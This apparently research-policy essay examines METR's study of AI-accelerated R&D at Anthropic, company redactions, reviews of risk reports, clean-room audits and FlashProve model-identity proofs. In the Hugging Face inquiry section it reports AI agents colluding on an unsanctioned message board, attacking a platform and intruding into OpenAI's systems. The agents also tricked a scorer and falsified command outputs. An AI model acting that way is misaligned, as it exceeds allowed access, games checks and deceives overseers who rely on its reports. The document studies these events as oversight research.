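METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

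The 1.5 to 2.8 interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we cannot tell from the fit which is right. The same problem arose with Li's scoring rules for estimating model size. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

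METR also lists reasons the index could be misleading. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and AI may be improving faster on these than on other tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look high by comparison. However, the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### What public models alone would have shown

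Outsiders had already seen signs of acceleration in April, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures of AI ability. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

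The unreleased models also helped METR distinguish a lasting change in the rate of progress from a single jump. thezvi notes that results from public models alone are compatible with a jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year. After six months, a one-off jump of 5 points on top of the old rate and a doubling of the rate would both give a gain of 10 points. After a year, the jump would give a gain of 15 points and the doubling a gain of 20.

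Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so METR had several months of data that outsiders could not see. If Anthropic releases these models, outsiders can check their scores and test this part of the finding, but they will still lack most of the evidence about what caused the acceleration.

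### What caused the acceleration

One possible cause of the doubled rate of progress was faster growth in training compute. Compute grows every year across the industry, but steady growth would explain only steady progress. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth was not the cause. An outsider could hardly have ruled it out, since even a good estimate of a closed model's training compute can be wrong by a factor of three.

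METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra unit. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but they are hard to interpret. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR gave these polls little weight because a person can work much faster without the company's models improving much faster.

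Outsiders can make a similar calculation from published figures. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

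METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress within 12 months. It found no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### What the study leaves open about labour and computing

METR found that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the computing power used in experiments may still have contributed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion.

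Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If both inputs double, progress doubles too. If only labour doubles, progress rises 1.46-fold, which is 46 percent of the full increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent, and that this favours regulations that restrict research compute.

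The two percentages measure somewhat different things. If Anthropic bought more research chips because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole increase. But a regulator who wants to know what a cap on research compute would achieve needs to separate the two inputs.

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, so it cannot be used to estimate σ. METR's published findings do not determine σ either. Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive. Suppose also that progress is proportional to research effort, as calculated by Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights on research labor and compute. The table shows how far research compute would have to exceed its old trend for progress to double.

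| σ | Extra research compute needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

Someone who knew both the productivity gain and the extra research compute could work out σ from this model, but outsiders have no reliable figure for either. The absence of a bottleneck does not determine σ, because even a company whose researchers and experiments were perfect complements would have none if it had bought enough chips for both.

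The study weakens the case for one extreme combination, in which σ is near 0 and research compute stayed on its old trend. If both were true, AI could not have produced most of a doubling by making researchers more productive. Testing that combination properly would require the figures for research compute.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

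Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them more fully. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

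METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

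Readers must also trust METR's independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

During the study, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. Gan's race model assumes that companies devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety, and the check could have replaced that assumption with a measurement for one company.

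### Reviews of companies' own risk reports

A reviewer who sees the private version of a company's report can compare it with the public one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

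In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which nobody could have established from that report alone.

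An earlier review concerned Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the claim but not with Anthropic's case for it. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that only someone with the individual answers could catch. In a survey of 20 people, that would move the result by 5 percentage points.

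From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Here, evidence that outsiders could gather supported the conclusion better than Anthropic's internal survey did.

METR could not examine everything in this review either. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

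### The Hugging Face inquiry

A company can also limit an inquiry by narrowing its questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and Greenblatt then worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning.

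The transcripts showed how the break-in developed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working in isolation, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified the output of a command, although the cases the researchers saw were easy-to-notice trials. An outsider with black-box access could not have found the message board, the agents' reasons for joining the attack or the falsified outputs.

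OpenAI redacted no other information important to the conclusions unless the researchers noted it. But the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes.

The inquiry's data came almost entirely from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. Anyone using the inquiry to estimate how often such incidents occur would therefore be relying on a period the company chose because it contained an incident.

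Anthropic allowed METR to study a broad question but removed much of the evidence, while OpenAI allowed a narrow question and removed little. Readers can see where evidence was redacted, but they can't tell which questions fell outside the agreed scope unless the investigators list them, as these investigators did.

Wider access across several companies is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR found no important redactions beyond those the study mentions. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. According to The Decoder, METR urged companies after the Hugging Face incident to log such incidents systematically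 and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings.

### Running the analysis in a clean room

In all these cases, people saw the evidence and then negotiated what they could publish. With a clean room, the company and the outsider agree beforehand what kind of results can be released. The company loads its data into a secured computer system, and the outsider loads a program that runs on the data. The outsider never sees the data, and only results of the agreed kind leave the system.

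Such a system could estimate σ for a real company in four steps:

1. The company loads its research compute, its number of researchers, their pay and the price of computing for each quarter.
2. The outsider supplies the regression, and both sides agree to release only σ and its standard error.
3. The program runs once.
4. Both sides publish the result, whatever it is.

Because the company agrees to the release before it knows the result, it cannot withhold an unwelcome one. Rivals learn one number about how the company substitutes computing for labour, and nothing about its algorithms.

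The method has two weaknesses. A company could load false figures, so an auditor would need to compare a sample of them with invoices and payrolls. Too many results can reveal the data behind them. If one program reports that a company's safety spending averaged $40 million a year over two years, and another reports an average of $50 million over those two years plus a third year, anyone can calculate that the company spent $70 million in the third year. The agreement must therefore limit the total number of results as well as the content of each.

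Regulators could apply the same idea to estimates of model size. If companies gave a regulator their true parameter counts, the regulator could run Li's method on the models and publish only the typical error. Outsiders would then know how well the relation found in open models transfers to closed ones, without learning the size of any particular model.

### Proofs that a stated model gave an answer

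Cryptography can prove some claims without anyone having to trust an auditor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. Changing the weights would change the fingerprint.
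2. The provider runs the model and returns a reply.
3. It also computes a proof that the weights behind the fingerprint produce this reply to this input.
4. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

One problem with testing closed systems is that the provider may serve one model to evaluators and another to customers. A model fingerprint could solve this, because an evaluator could record it during a safety test and customers could check that their replies match it.

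Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. To produce proofs, FlashProve used about 72 times as much time on each graphics chip as standard software running the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

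Proving every reply would take an impractical amount of computing, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a provider secretly sends 1 percent of requests to a cheaper model. If the auditor picks 300 past requests at random, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one went to the cheaper model, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. Proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7 percent to the computing time that the benchmark measured.

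FlashProve cannot yet exactly check replies from ordinary AI services. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the prototype uses whole-number arithmetic, while most services use faster arithmetic with rounding errors. None of 192 stored replies from a conventional service matched the whole-number version's preferred word at every position, although nobody had swapped the model. A looser test would accept such replies but give less assurance. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

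The software might also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify the mathematical protocol and a slow version of the checking program. This verification does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program all match.

Even a flawless proof would show only that a reply came from a particular set of weights. It would not show how much compute the company used in training, whether the model behaves differently in untested situations, or whether other customers get the same model. To show that a training run stayed below a legal threshold, a company would need a proof about the run itself. At a similar overhead, proving every step would take about 72 times as much compute as the training.

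### What companies must disclose

Regulators, like company insiders and invited evaluators, see some private information, because some laws require developers to share it with them. The table compares the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice with California's frontier-AI law, SB 53. The California duties listed apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

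| Fact | EU | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count and training compute | the EU's AI Office, on request | no general duty |
| Content of the training data | public summary | no duty under this law |
| Safety framework | the AI Office, under the code; public summary where needed | public |
| Risk assessment of a new model | the AI Office, under the code; public summary where needed | public summary at release |
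| Serious incidents | the AI Office | the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Risks from internal use | mainly the safety framework | regular summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Cost of safety work, research compute and speed-up from AI | no specific duty | no specific duty |

EU regulators can therefore obtain a model's size and training compute, two of the facts that outsiders spend the most effort estimating, but the public receives neither. A regulator who wanted to apply Laufer and colleagues' model of safety floors would still not know the costs that determine whether a floor helps or backfires.

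The rules on internal use are less extensive, although METR's study shows how much can happen before a release. Kwon and Casper noted that California receives only summaries, which are not independently checked. If a summary resembled Anthropic's public August report, with "not yet by a factor of 2" instead of a central estimate just below 2, the state would have no obvious reason to investigate.

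Under SB 53, a company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers received a similar description of redactions under METR's agreement with Anthropic. Neither arrangement gives an independent person the power to decide that a redaction goes too far.

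### Secrecy and checkability

The case for secrecy is strongest for technical methods. If Anthropic published the algorithms that improved its training, rivals could copy them, which would increase the danger if faster AI progress is dangerous. Race models differ on whether rivals should know how fast a company is moving, but this matters little for Anthropic's redactions, because METR published the pace of progress and Anthropic withheld much of the explanation for it.

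The case for secrecy is weaker for totals and ratios. If Anthropic disclosed that its research compute had grown, say, 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 as before, a rival would learn little about how to build a better model, but outsiders could use the figure to check METR's 80 percent estimate against Tadepalli's objection. Disclosing the share of computing power used for safety would reveal no algorithm, although it might embarrass the company or show rivals how much it was devoting to speed.

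Secrets about method also become less useful to rivals over time. At the rate of improvement that Bucknall and colleagues cite, after two years a rival would need only an eighth of the computation to get the same performance, so the old method would help it much less. A company could therefore publish a fingerprint of the redacted pages now and the pages themselves in two years. Readers could then check that nobody had altered the pages in the meantime, but not that they were accurate. Details of safeguards might have to stay secret for longer, because a way around them could still work after two years.

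Some readers want the government to see the evidence sooner. thezvi accepts that the study required redactions but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Officials could then have other experts examine the evidence without giving it to competitors. They would also need technical staff who could challenge METR's interpretation, since two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject frequently helped METR reach its conclusions.
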